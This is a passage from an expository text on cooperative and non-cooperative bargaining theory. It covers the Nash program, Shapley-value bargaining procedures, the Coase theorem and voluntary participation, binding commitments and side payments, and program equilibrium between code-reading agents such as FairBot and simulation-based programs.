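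When A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, another dollar adds 1.5 per cent to A's utility. It adds 3 per cent to B's money, but only about 1.5 per cent to B's utility, which is the square root of that money. No other division of 100 makes the two utility percentages equal. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) shows how the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks. The result holds only if the probabilities change smoothly, and it excludes equilibria in which both players ask for impossibly large amounts.

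Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has the players take turns instead. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer in the next round. They can continue like this forever, but a payoff one round later is worth only δ times as much. Suppose both care only about money, and let x be the fraction that a proposer can keep. A player who rejects an offer will keep x in the next round, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx, so x + δx = 1, which gives

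- 1/(1 + δ) to the proposer
- δ/(1 + δ) to the responder.

With δ = 0.9, A gets 52.6 dollars and B gets 47.4. With δ = 0.99, the shares are 50.25 and 49.75. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the game has many Nash equilibria. The others rely on threats that a player would not carry out. For example, B might threaten to refuse anything below 80, but if A offered 60, B could get only 52.6 a round later by refusing.

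Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as δ approaches 1. Suppose again that B's utility is the square root of its money, and that δ is the chance that talks continue after a rejection. With δ = 0.9, A gets 70.1 if it proposes first and 63.1 if B does. The product of the two utilities is about 383 in both cases. As δ approaches 1, A's share in both cases approaches 66.7, where the product is greatest.

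The model also shows that an even split depends on Nash's assumption of equal skill, which here means equal patience. If both players care only about money but A's δ is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 71.4 when it proposes first and 64.3 when B does.

Other bargaining rules lead to other solutions. In a procedure that Hervé Moulin published in 1984, both players bid a probability, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other player rejects it, that player gets to make a final offer with the probability that the winner bid, and otherwise both get nothing. In the square-root example, both bid 0.618. If A proposes, B could reject the proposal for a 0.618 chance of taking all 100 dollars. That chance gives B an expected utility of 6.18, the same as 38.2 dollars for certain, so A has to offer B 38.2 dollars.

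A then keeps 61.8 instead of 66.7. This is Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Serrano attributes the difference to what the players can threaten. When Rubinstein's players are patient, every offer they would make is close to the final agreement, while Moulin's players can threaten to take everything.

### When a rejected proposer has to leave

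With three or more players, smaller groups may also be able to earn something on their own if the full group doesn't agree. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) presents a procedure that takes this into account. In its simplest version, one player, chosen at random, proposes a division to everyone. If they all accept, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with what it can earn alone, and the rest start again with a new random draw.

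Suppose A, B and C use this procedure to divide their 90 dollars. If B and C refuse A's proposal, A leaves and B and C have 30 to divide. Whichever of them the draw picks can keep all 30, because the other earns nothing alone. Each would therefore get 15 on average, so A can offer them 15 each and keep 60. The same reasoning gives B's and C's proposals.

| Proposer | Worth of the other two | A gets | B gets | C gets |
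|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 48 | 24 | 42 | 24 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | | 38 | 29 | 23 |

Each agent's average payoff is its Shapley value because the proposer keeps what it adds to the other two. Averaging over the random choice of proposer replaces averaging over the orders in which the agents could join.

The draw of the proposer matters less if a rejected proposer usually stays in the bargaining. If it stays with probability 0.9, A's proposal becomes (40.2, 27.6, 22.2), and the average over the three possible proposers is still (38, 29, 23). Hart and Mas-Colell proved the result for every game in which adding members never lowers a group's worth, as long as strategies depend only on which players remain and on the current offer.

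Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure also applies without transferable utility. If only the full group can earn anything, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the chance of having to leave shrinks. In general games without transferable utility, it approaches the Maschler-Owen value, the third extension of the Shapley value in Hart's comparison. Hart and Mas-Colell found that, within a certain class, every variation of their procedure that leads to the Shapley value under transferable utility leads to the Maschler-Owen value without it. This is a limited reason to prefer that value to the other extensions. Serrano reports that Geoffroy de Clippel used a different procedure that also leads to the Shapley value under transferable utility but gives a different result without it.

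The procedure also helps explain how the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Suppose the draw picks one of the two right-glove owners in the three-player glove example. This player offers the other two 50 cents each, which is what they would expect if they refused, and keeps nothing. The proposer and the left glove's owner could make a dollar together, but under the rules they cannot sign a separate deal.

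### Bidding for the right to propose

In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, A gets 60 or 24 dollars, depending on who is drawn to propose. Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein's *Bidding for the Surplus* replaces the draw with an auction. Each player offers a payment to each of the others for the right to propose. The player whose total offers exceed the total offered to it by the most wins, pays what it offered, and proposes a division. If the others refuse, the proposer leaves without getting its payments back, and the others play the same game among themselves.

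In equilibrium, A, B and C make the following bids. A negative bid means that the bidder asks the other player for money.

| Bidder | Bid to A | Bid to B | Bid to C | Bidder keeps if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 14 | 8 | 60 − 22 = 38 |
| B | 14 | | −1 | 42 − 13 = 29 |
| C | 8 | −1 | | 30 − 7 = 23 |

A offers the others 22 in total and they offer A 22. B and C also each offer as much as they are offered, so the three tie and any of them may win. If A wins, it pays B 14 and C 8, then proposes 15 for each of them, so B ends up with 29 and C with 23. The players get these same amounts whoever wins, so the procedure gives them their Shapley value every time, not just on average. However, A must have 22 dollars before the client pays, so the procedure can fail when players start with little money.

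### How the core can emerge

Bargaining can produce a core division only if the procedure lets a dissatisfied group act. In 1994, Motty Perry and Philip Reny designed a procedure that does this by letting any player make a proposal at any moment. If C proposes to take 35 of the 90 dollars, A or B can immediately suggest that the two of them leave and split 60. When strategies don't depend on past offers, the players end up with a core division.

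Such procedures usually don't determine which core division the players reach. Serrano notes that to make every core division possible, theorists have to remove the advantage of proposing first. For example, they have chosen the proposer at random or had an outsider make the proposals.

### Other protocols, other outcomes

Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta published a model in 1993 that differs from Hart and Mas-Colell's in two ways. First, a proposer may invite only some of the players, and if they all accept, they leave with their earnings. Second, a player who rejects a proposal stays and makes the next one, which pushes very patient players towards equal shares, as in Ray's example of permanent agreements.

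In the three-agent example, A, B and C then all sign and get about 30 dollars each. A loses the advantage that gave it 38 dollars under the other procedure, because its best alternative is to split 60 dollars with B, who would also insist on half.

Now suppose the three could earn only 80 together, with the pairs' worths unchanged. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, all three would still sign, and A, B and C would get about 34.7, 25.7 and 19.7 on average. Under Chatterjee and colleagues' rules, the outcome depends on who starts. If C starts, all three sign, and A and B get about 30 each and C about 20. If A or B starts, those two sign with each other for 30 each, C gets nothing, and the players lose the extra 20 dollars. The three can therefore fail to sign together even though the core contains many divisions of the 80. Under Chatterjee and colleagues' rules, very patient players are sure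 to all sign, whoever starts, only if equal shares are in the core. At 80 they are not, because A and B would get 53.3 between them and could earn 60 as a pair.

A player may even want to delay. Suppose any two of players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 100 together, player 1 can earn 50 with any one of them, and no other group earns anything. If player 1 starts, a partner would demand nearly all of the 50, so player 1 does better by making an offer that nobody will accept. Two of the others then sign with each other, and the third can only work with player 1, so those two split their 50 equally.

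Serrano also compares two procedures in a game where player 1 can earn 54 with either of two others, all three can earn 60 together, and no other group earns anything. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure gives an average of (38, 11, 11), which is outside the core because player 1 and either partner together get less than the 54 they could earn without the third player. In Serrano's own procedure, player 1 always proposes. Anyone who accepts takes the money and leaves, and anyone who refuses settles with player 1 alone under a fixed rule. The result is (54, 3, 3), which is in the core.

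So these models link each solution, including the Shapley value, to particular bargaining rules. They do not show that rational players will agree on any of these solutions in general, and a reader who doubts the rules can doubt the solution. For this reason, Serrano is reluctant to call the models "foundations". Rasmusen (2020) writes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that no non-cooperative model of bargaining among more than two players has become standard.

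### The enforcer is still there

Theorists use these models to derive the terms of an agreement, but they assume that something enforces it once the players accept. In the model, the game ends when B and C accept A's proposal of (60, 15, 15). In practice, if the client pays A, A still has to decide whether to pay the others. If the model included this decision as a final move, with no penalty and no future dealings, A would keep everything. B and C would foresee this and refuse to work with A. Any pair would have the same problem, so nobody would cooperate.

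Nash's 1953 paper therefore keeps the umpire, to "enforce contracts or commitments". The umpire must also enforce the bargaining rules. After B and C refuse A's proposal, they have 30 dollars to share, although all three could still earn 90. All three would gain if B and C let A back in, but if they expect to do that, the threat of exclusion no longer determines what A has to offer. The umpire must therefore keep A out against the wishes of all three, unless something beyond their control does so, such as A taking another job. In the bidding procedure, someone also has to make the winner pay.

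Serrano argues that enforcement does not separate cooperative from non-cooperative game theory, because non-cooperative theorists also assume that the outcome of the players' moves takes effect. This is a fair point about definitions, but the agreements in these models are still not self-enforcing, so players without an enforcer cannot rely on them.

### Who has to know the worths?

Serrano also observes that the rules of many of these procedures depend on the characteristic function, so an organiser who does not know what each group could earn may be unable to run them. An organiser who does know can calculate the Shapley value, tell the players to agree on it, and give them nothing if they don't. Agreeing is then an equilibrium, but the same scheme would make agreeing on any other solution an equilibrium too, so it explains none of them.

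One reply is to write the rules in terms of physical outcomes. An organiser who doesn't know how much each player values money can still let the players propose ways to divide what a client pays. Serrano argues that theorists can adapt many of the procedures in this way. The players still need to know what they could earn after a refusal. For example, A has to know that B and C could earn 30 together before it can safely offer them 15 each.

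Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, start from a game in which players choose strategies, rather than from coalition worths. They add several stages of bargaining, in which proposers commit to threats. They find links to the Shapley value when utility is transferable. When it is not, they show that the usual description of what coalitions can achieve may be inadequate even in ordinary markets where people exchange goods. This approach relies less on the characteristic function but more on commitment.

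Private information makes the problem harder. De Clippel, Jack Fanning and Kareen Rozen have derived Myerson's extension of the Nash solution from a bargaining game, but they assume that private information can be verified, so players need no incentive to report it honestly. Serrano considers cooperation under incomplete information under-studied. He also cites Vicente Salas-Fumás, who thinks researchers in the Nash program give too little attention to the costs of carrying out an agreement.

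### What people do

Nash, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering published one of the first experiments on coalitions in 1954. Groups of people talked freely about which coalitions to form and how to divide the proceeds. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) write in *An experiment on the Nash program* that the 1954 results depended on personality differences and even on where people sat around the table, factors that a characteristic function does not include.

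Chessa and colleagues tested two procedures that should lead to the Shapley value. They recruited 176 students in Osaka. Eighty used Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which players make offers to each other. The other 96 used Eyal Winter's procedure, in which players take turns stating how much they want for themselves, and a coalition forms as soon as a player's demand fits within what some group can earn. The students played four different four-player games twice each, with new partners and roles every time, and received cash for two randomly chosen rounds.

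In theory, all four players should sign in every round. They did so 61.9 per cent of the time with offers and 40.1 per cent with demands. In one game, which included a player who added nothing to any group, the researchers counted an agreement among the other three as a success. A proposer making an offer can offer only what the group could pay, whereas players making demands can together ask for more than that.

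When everyone did sign, the demands led to divisions closer to the Shapley value. In one game, four players had 200 points to divide, and the averages were as follows.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 44.2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 60.8 |
| With offers | 47.1 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| With demands | 44.2 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 56.9 |

The students who made offers came close to an equal split. In another game, they gave the weakest player 45.5 points on average, about twice its Shapley value of 22.1. They also gave 13 of 100 points to the player who added nothing. The comparison leaves out the groups that failed to agree, which were the majority under the demand procedure. When those groups are included, neither procedure gave players their Shapley value on average. An organiser choosing between the procedures would have to decide whether getting everyone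 to agree matters more than rewarding what each player contributes.

Players in other experiments also tended to favour equality, though with exceptions. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth studied a monopolist facing two weaker players, much like the glove owners' situation. Chessa and colleagues report that the results came close to the Shapley value overall, but that players often split the money equally. In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) had people play simulated glove games, and the participants found coalitions consistent with the core in about 42 per cent of 62 trials.

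Strong players sometimes get less than any of these solutions would give them. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) confirmed in a laboratory and on two online platforms that bargainers often exclude the one with the most resources. Strong bargainers claim larger shares, and weak ones expect this, so they approach each other first. In the three-agent example, B and C might exclude A if they assumed it would ask for too much, even though they would earn only 30 dollars without it.

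Late in life, Nash proposed a different way to model cooperation, in which players accept one another as agents. Nagel, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*, tested this with groups of three people over many rounds. In each round, players could hand their power to another player, who then chose how to divide the coalition's earnings. The handover was binding for that round, but nobody enforced promises to share.

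The method was quite successful at getting people to cooperate. In single rounds, strong players who became agents often chose divisions close to the Shapley value. Across all rounds, however, an equal split was the best prediction for about 80 per cent of groups, partly because agents who kept too much tended to lose the role.

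## If agreements bind, will agents reach the best joint outcome?

Many groups in these experiments left money unclaimed. Economists usually expect players who know all the facts and can sign enforceable contracts at no cost to keep bargaining until nothing is wasted, because any waste means another deal would make everyone better off. The core and the Shapley value both divide the grand coalition's full worth, so using them involves the assumption that players will reach such an outcome.

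The argument goes back to a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a steel mill costs a laundry 50 dollars a day, and a filter would cost the mill 20. If the mill has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay the mill between 20 and 50 dollars to fit the filter. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the mill will fit the filter at its own expense, because compensating the laundry would cost more. The mill fits the filter in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it.

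George Stigler named this idea the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes it as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for it: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) notes that most economists believe the theorem, although nobody has proved it in full generality.

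Private information can keep players from reaching the best joint outcome, as it did for the buyer and the seller. So can groups that leave to sign their own agreements, as in Ray and Vohra's market with five sellers. Players with full information and binding contracts can also fail to reach it because of how they make their promises, or because they do better by refusing to take part.

### Promises that each player makes alone

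In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let players make binding promises before a game. The players simultaneously announce what they will pay one another after each possible outcome. A promise takes effect without anyone having to accept it. The players then choose their actions, knowing all the promises.

In the main example, A and B can each contribute to something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth $4 to each, the second is worth another $3 to each, and contributing costs $5.

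| | B contributes | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A refuses | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and without promises both agents refuse to contribute. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 dollars for contributing. An agent that refuses while the other contributes still gains 2 in the game but loses the 2 it was promised. Both contributing is therefore an equilibrium, and the two payments cancel out.

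However, A can do better with a different promise. If B still promises A 2 dollars, A can offer B 1.10 for every contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.80, 2.20 | −0.10, 3.10 |
| A refuses | 2.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by refusing, whatever B does. B can see this, and contributes because a payoff of 0.10 is better than nothing. A has raised its own payoff from 2 to 2.90 but reduced the total from 4 to 3. B has the same incentive, so the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

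Jackson and Wilkie explain the failure with what they call a solo payoff, which is the most a player could secure if it were the only one making promises. Here it is 3 dollars for each agent. A player can always cancel the other's promises by promising the same payments back, and then add promises of its own. Any equilibrium with definite promises must therefore give each agent at least 3 dollars, but the best outcome yields only 4 dollars in total, so no such equilibrium exists. In the remaining equilibria, the agents choose their promises at random, and all of these equilibria are inefficient.

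Whether promises of payment lead to cooperation depends on the payoffs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 2 each, defecting gained 1 whatever the other player did. If each player promises the other 1 for cooperating, both cooperate. A could instead pay B slightly more than 1 to cooperate while A defected, but A would have no reason to, since it would end up with slightly less than 2. Jackson and Wilkie's conditions imply that promises can support mutual cooperation in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma only if defecting gains no more against a cooperator than against a defector.

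Jackson and Wilkie proved that groups of three or more can do better than pairs can, because their promises can support any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. A player in a larger group can rule out one of its own actions by promising a large sum, M, to each of two others if it takes that action. In a pair, the other player could cancel this by promising the money back, but in a group of three, a player would have to promise back 2M while receiving only M. Two players can get the same protection by having a third party with no stake in the game receive the penalties.

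This makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including any in which nobody contributes. The proof also assumes that players choose their promises separately. If all but one of them can coordinate, they can jointly cancel the remaining player's promises, and much the same problem returns. Cooperative game theory assumes that groups can coordinate in this way.

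A contract that takes effect only when both parties sign it avoids the difficulty, as long as neither can add a promise of its own afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids any other contract between the parties. A theorem about learning agents likewise relies on contracts that bind only if the other agents accept them. Alternating offers may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that they increase one particular kind of efficiency when there are two players, although Jackson and Wilkie thought they would make little difference.

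### When joining is voluntary

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that if agreements are truly voluntary, players must first decide separately whether to take part. Only those who join then bargain with one another.

Suppose each of three agents can contribute to a shared project. Contributing costs an agent $1 and gives each of the three $0.60, so an agent acting alone would lose $0.40 by contributing. Agents who sign an agreement do whatever is best for the signers as a group.

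| Number who sign | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | – | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three agents are about to sign, any one of them can raise its payoff from 0.80 to 1.20 by staying out. If only two are about to sign, neither wants to withdraw, because the project would collapse and its payoff would fall from 0.20 to 0. So exactly two sign, and the group earns a third less than it could have. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because one signer can achieve nothing alone.

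Each agent would like to be the outsider, and they may have no way to settle who it will be. If all three sign with the same probability, they are willing to randomise only when that probability is 1/2. All three then sign one time in eight, and each agent earns 0.30 on average. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarises Dixit and Olson's result that, in this kind of equilibrium, the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows.

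The agents could add a clause that voids the agreement unless all three sign. An agent that refuses would then get 0 instead of 0.80, so all three would sign. But if C refuses, A and B can earn 0.20 each by signing a new agreement without C. If C expects this, it will refuse and collect 1.20. The clause works only if A and B can commit not to sign a new agreement without C. They could each leave a deposit of more than 0.20 with someone who will keep it if they sign one, but that person must also refuse any offer to return the money.

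Many environmental treaties contain a clause of this kind, under which the treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, judges that the threat to abandon the treaty if too few join is rarely credible. Treaties also usually attract more members than the minimum, so one country's refusal would not stop them from taking effect. The panel suggests that the clause may instead help countries coordinate. Even countries that don't intend to sign a treaty often support including such a clause. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) explains this support with a model in which the clause sustains a partial coalition.

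Dixit and Olson's result depends on outsiders staying out after the others sign. Once A and B have signed, a contribution from C would be worth 1.20 to them together and cost C 0.40. They could pay C 0.80 to contribute, leaving C with 1.60 and A and B with 0.40 each. The group would earn the full 2.40, but C would have even more reason to hold out at first. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) studies bargaining in which the players renegotiate any contract that some of them have not joined. If the talks are unlikely to break off, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once.

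Some defenders of Coase object that the example breaks the condition on property rights, because the signers cannot stop an outsider from benefiting. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore constructed a case in which outsiders can be excluded. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 8.

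Suppose one family refuses to take part and later buys access for half of what access is worth to it. The other family then gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from buying the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from buying the basic one, so it buys the basic cable. The family that refused gains 10. A family therefore does better by refusing if the other goes ahead, but if both refuse, neither gets electricity.

This depends on the reluctant family being able to ignore offers without making one itself, an assumption that Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they later found under different assumptions that two players always reach an efficient outcome in the equilibria they considered. With more than two players, voluntary participation can make every such equilibrium inefficient.

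People seem to do somewhat better than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment in which groups playing the two-stage game fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted.

### Commitments used as threats

A player can also use a binding promise as a threat. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other. The best joint outcome is for A to swerve while B goes straight, which gives A 1 and B 2. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash.

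Suppose A can commit first, and promises to pay B 20 if A swerves while B goes straight. A would now rather crash than swerve and pay, so B has to swerve. A gets 2, B gets nothing, and A never pays the 20. If B makes the matching promise at the same moment, both drivers go straight and lose 10 each.

The same tactic can capture most of the gains in a market. If only two of the earlier sellers were in the market, they would earn 16 dollars each by competing and 36 together as a cartel. Jackson and Wilkie's solo payoff is what one seller could get if it were the only one able to make promises. This seller promises to pay the other a ruinous sum if it sells anything except 7.2 units itself. The other can then earn at most 5.76 dollars by selling, so the first seller offers it slightly more than that to sell nothing. The first seller keeps about 28.80 dollars, and the other's earnings fall from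 16 to about 5.76.

If both sellers make this threat at once, the price falls to zero. Better enforcement also makes these threats more credible. An agent could move first by using a smart contract, a program that releases money by fixed rules.

### Committing in small steps

Geffner and colleagues restore efficiency by limiting how much players can commit at one time. In each round, every player may pledge to pay others, or to destroy some of its own money, after particular outcomes. The pledges are capped, public and binding. Everyone then votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes against, the pledging ends and the players choose their actions with all the pledges in force.

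Gradual pledges solve Jackson and Wilkie's contribution game. In every round, A and B each pledge to destroy another 10 cents of their own money if they refuse to contribute while the other contributes. After 20 rounds, neither gains by refusing when the other contributes. Both can then contribute and get 2 dollars each without destroying any money.

If either agent pledges something else or stops early, both refuse to contribute and get nothing. The threat is credible because an agent that contributed alone would still lose 1 dollar, and pledges from a single round are too small to change that. A's earlier trick needed a payment of more than 1 dollar in one round. Under the cap, B can end the pledging as soon as A starts to try it.

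Making pledges gradually can also help agents share the gains. Suppose A and B each get 0 under an old plan. If both adopt a new plan, A gets 10 and B gets −3, and if they choose different plans, each gets −2. In a single round of unlimited promises, A would offer B only 1, because that is enough to remove B's reason to abandon the new plan alone. B would end up with −2, worse than under the old plan. If promises can rise by at most 1 per round, A can raise its promise to 6 in six steps, while B threatens to return to the old plan if A stops short. A then ends up with 4 and B with 3.

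The general theorem takes a Nash equilibrium of any finite game as the fallback. With a small enough cap, players can reach any division of the largest possible total that gives each of them strictly more than the fallback, and they can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If players can only destroy money, not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that every player strictly prefers to the fallback.

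The fallback must survive small changes in the payoffs, as most equilibria do. In one counterexample, the fallback gives each player 5, and another outcome would give each 6. But one player is indifferent between two actions in the fallback, so the other player can undo it with a tiny pledge. The resulting outcome is worth 9 to the player who pledged and 2 to the other.

Someone also has to enforce the cap, because A could exploit B as before if it could make a large binding promise outside the process. The process may also take many rounds. The number of rounds grows with the size of the payoffs and the number of players and actions, and a smaller cap requires more rounds. Software agents might get through thousands of rounds quickly, but Geffner and colleagues do not give a practical estimate of how small the cap must be.

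Their theorem shows that players can reach these outcomes but does not guarantee that they will. Players may disagree about which division to aim for, so Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares of the gains. Bad equilibria can remain, but they cannot be much worse than the original ones because any player can stop after the first round. The proofs rely on every player knowing all the payoffs. It is still an open question whether small commitments would also work for players with private information.

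## Can AI agents bind themselves by showing their code?

Geffner and colleagues' small pledges, like the other promises considered so far, need someone outside the game to enforce them. Software might need less outside enforcement. People who promise to cooperate cannot show anyone what they will do, but a program's code determines what it does, and other programs can read it. If B can see that A's program will cooperate whenever B's does, B may not have to rely on A's word or on a court.

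### Programs that read each other

Several theorists had explored this idea since the 1980s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it a general form. Each player submits a program that receives the text of all the other programs and then chooses that player's action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

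Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose both players submit this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. The programs avoid circularity because each only compares two texts and does not have to predict the other's action.

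Tennenholtz extended the result to any finite game with any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If the text of one player's program differs, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can. In equilibrium, the programs can reach any payoffs that the players could get from independently chosen strategies, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to. This is a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, but for a game played once.

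The punishments are also credible, because a player cannot change a program after submitting it. In the market with three sellers, programs can automatically carry out the threat to flood the market, so even the profit split (36, 0, 0) is a program equilibrium. As in repeated games, there are many equilibria, and mutual defection is still one of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Exact matching is also fragile. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either program makes both defect. Both also defect if one program words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Principals can avoid this by agreeing on the text beforehand, but agents that different companies build at different times will rarely match.

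### Conditional commitments in general

Programs are one kind of conditional commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) develops a theory that also covers contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements. The paper starts with two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other.

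The remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other commitment, not on the resulting action. For example, a shop can safely promise to match any price a competitor has printed, because the printed price is fixed before either promise takes effect. Every pair of commitments then determines what each player does. Players may also decline to commit and play the original game.

Kalai and colleagues proved that every finite two-player game has a set of such commitments whose equilibria include all the payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets at least the minimum the other could limit it to. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this kind of result to games with private information, using devices that let players disclose their information conditionally.

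The theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because it includes joint lotteries. Suppose two players each choose whether to fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, they get 5 each on average. If they randomise separately, the best equal outcome is an average of 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

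The players can replace the coin by each submitting a random number between 0 and 1 with their commitment. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and let the first player fight alone if the result is below 1/2. As long as one number is truly random, the other player cannot influence the result.

Choosing a commitment remains a problem. Kalai and colleagues imagine an estate agent's office with many contracts for the same sale, each of which takes effect only if the buyer and seller both sign it. Every contract that benefits both is an equilibrium, and the two are unlikely to pick the same one without talking first.

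### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces exact matching with a test of what the other program does, so differences in spacing or programming language no longer matter. The paper's program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

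Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if you can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", you can also prove the statement itself.

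Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the statement had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each would therefore cooperate, and the statement would be true.
3. Anyone can prove steps 1 and 2 from the texts of the programs, so it is provable that the statement is true if it has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

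By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only about statements it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim sounds provable for any statement.

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. If both programs instead cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, the same reasoning shows that both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that when one program of each kind meets, the one that requires proof of cooperation defects, and the other cooperates and gets nothing.

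A search through all possible proofs might never end, so FairBot as first described is not a practical program. Critch showed that two FairBots that search only proofs up to some length still cooperate if both limits are large enough. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to check results of this kind, but the results for some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

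FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but not with unconditional cooperators.

### Cooperating by simulation

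Running a large neural network is easy, even though proving anything useful about it may be impossible. A program could therefore run the other's code and copy its opponent's move, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies that move. With e = 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

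A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies the defection. The average is

3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

Submitting the simulating program yields 2 and always defecting yields 1 + 2e, so defecting gains nothing as long as e is at most 1/2. Defecting only some of the time yields an amount between these two, so it does no better. A smaller e lowers the payoff from defecting but makes the chains of simulations longer.

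These methods also work with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if it tolerates occasional outright cooperation. Principals therefore do not all have to choose the same method, although a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will still defect against all of these.

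### Three or more programs

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run starts an average of 2(1 − e) new simulations. When e = 0.1, this average is 1.8, so the number of simulations usually grows without end.
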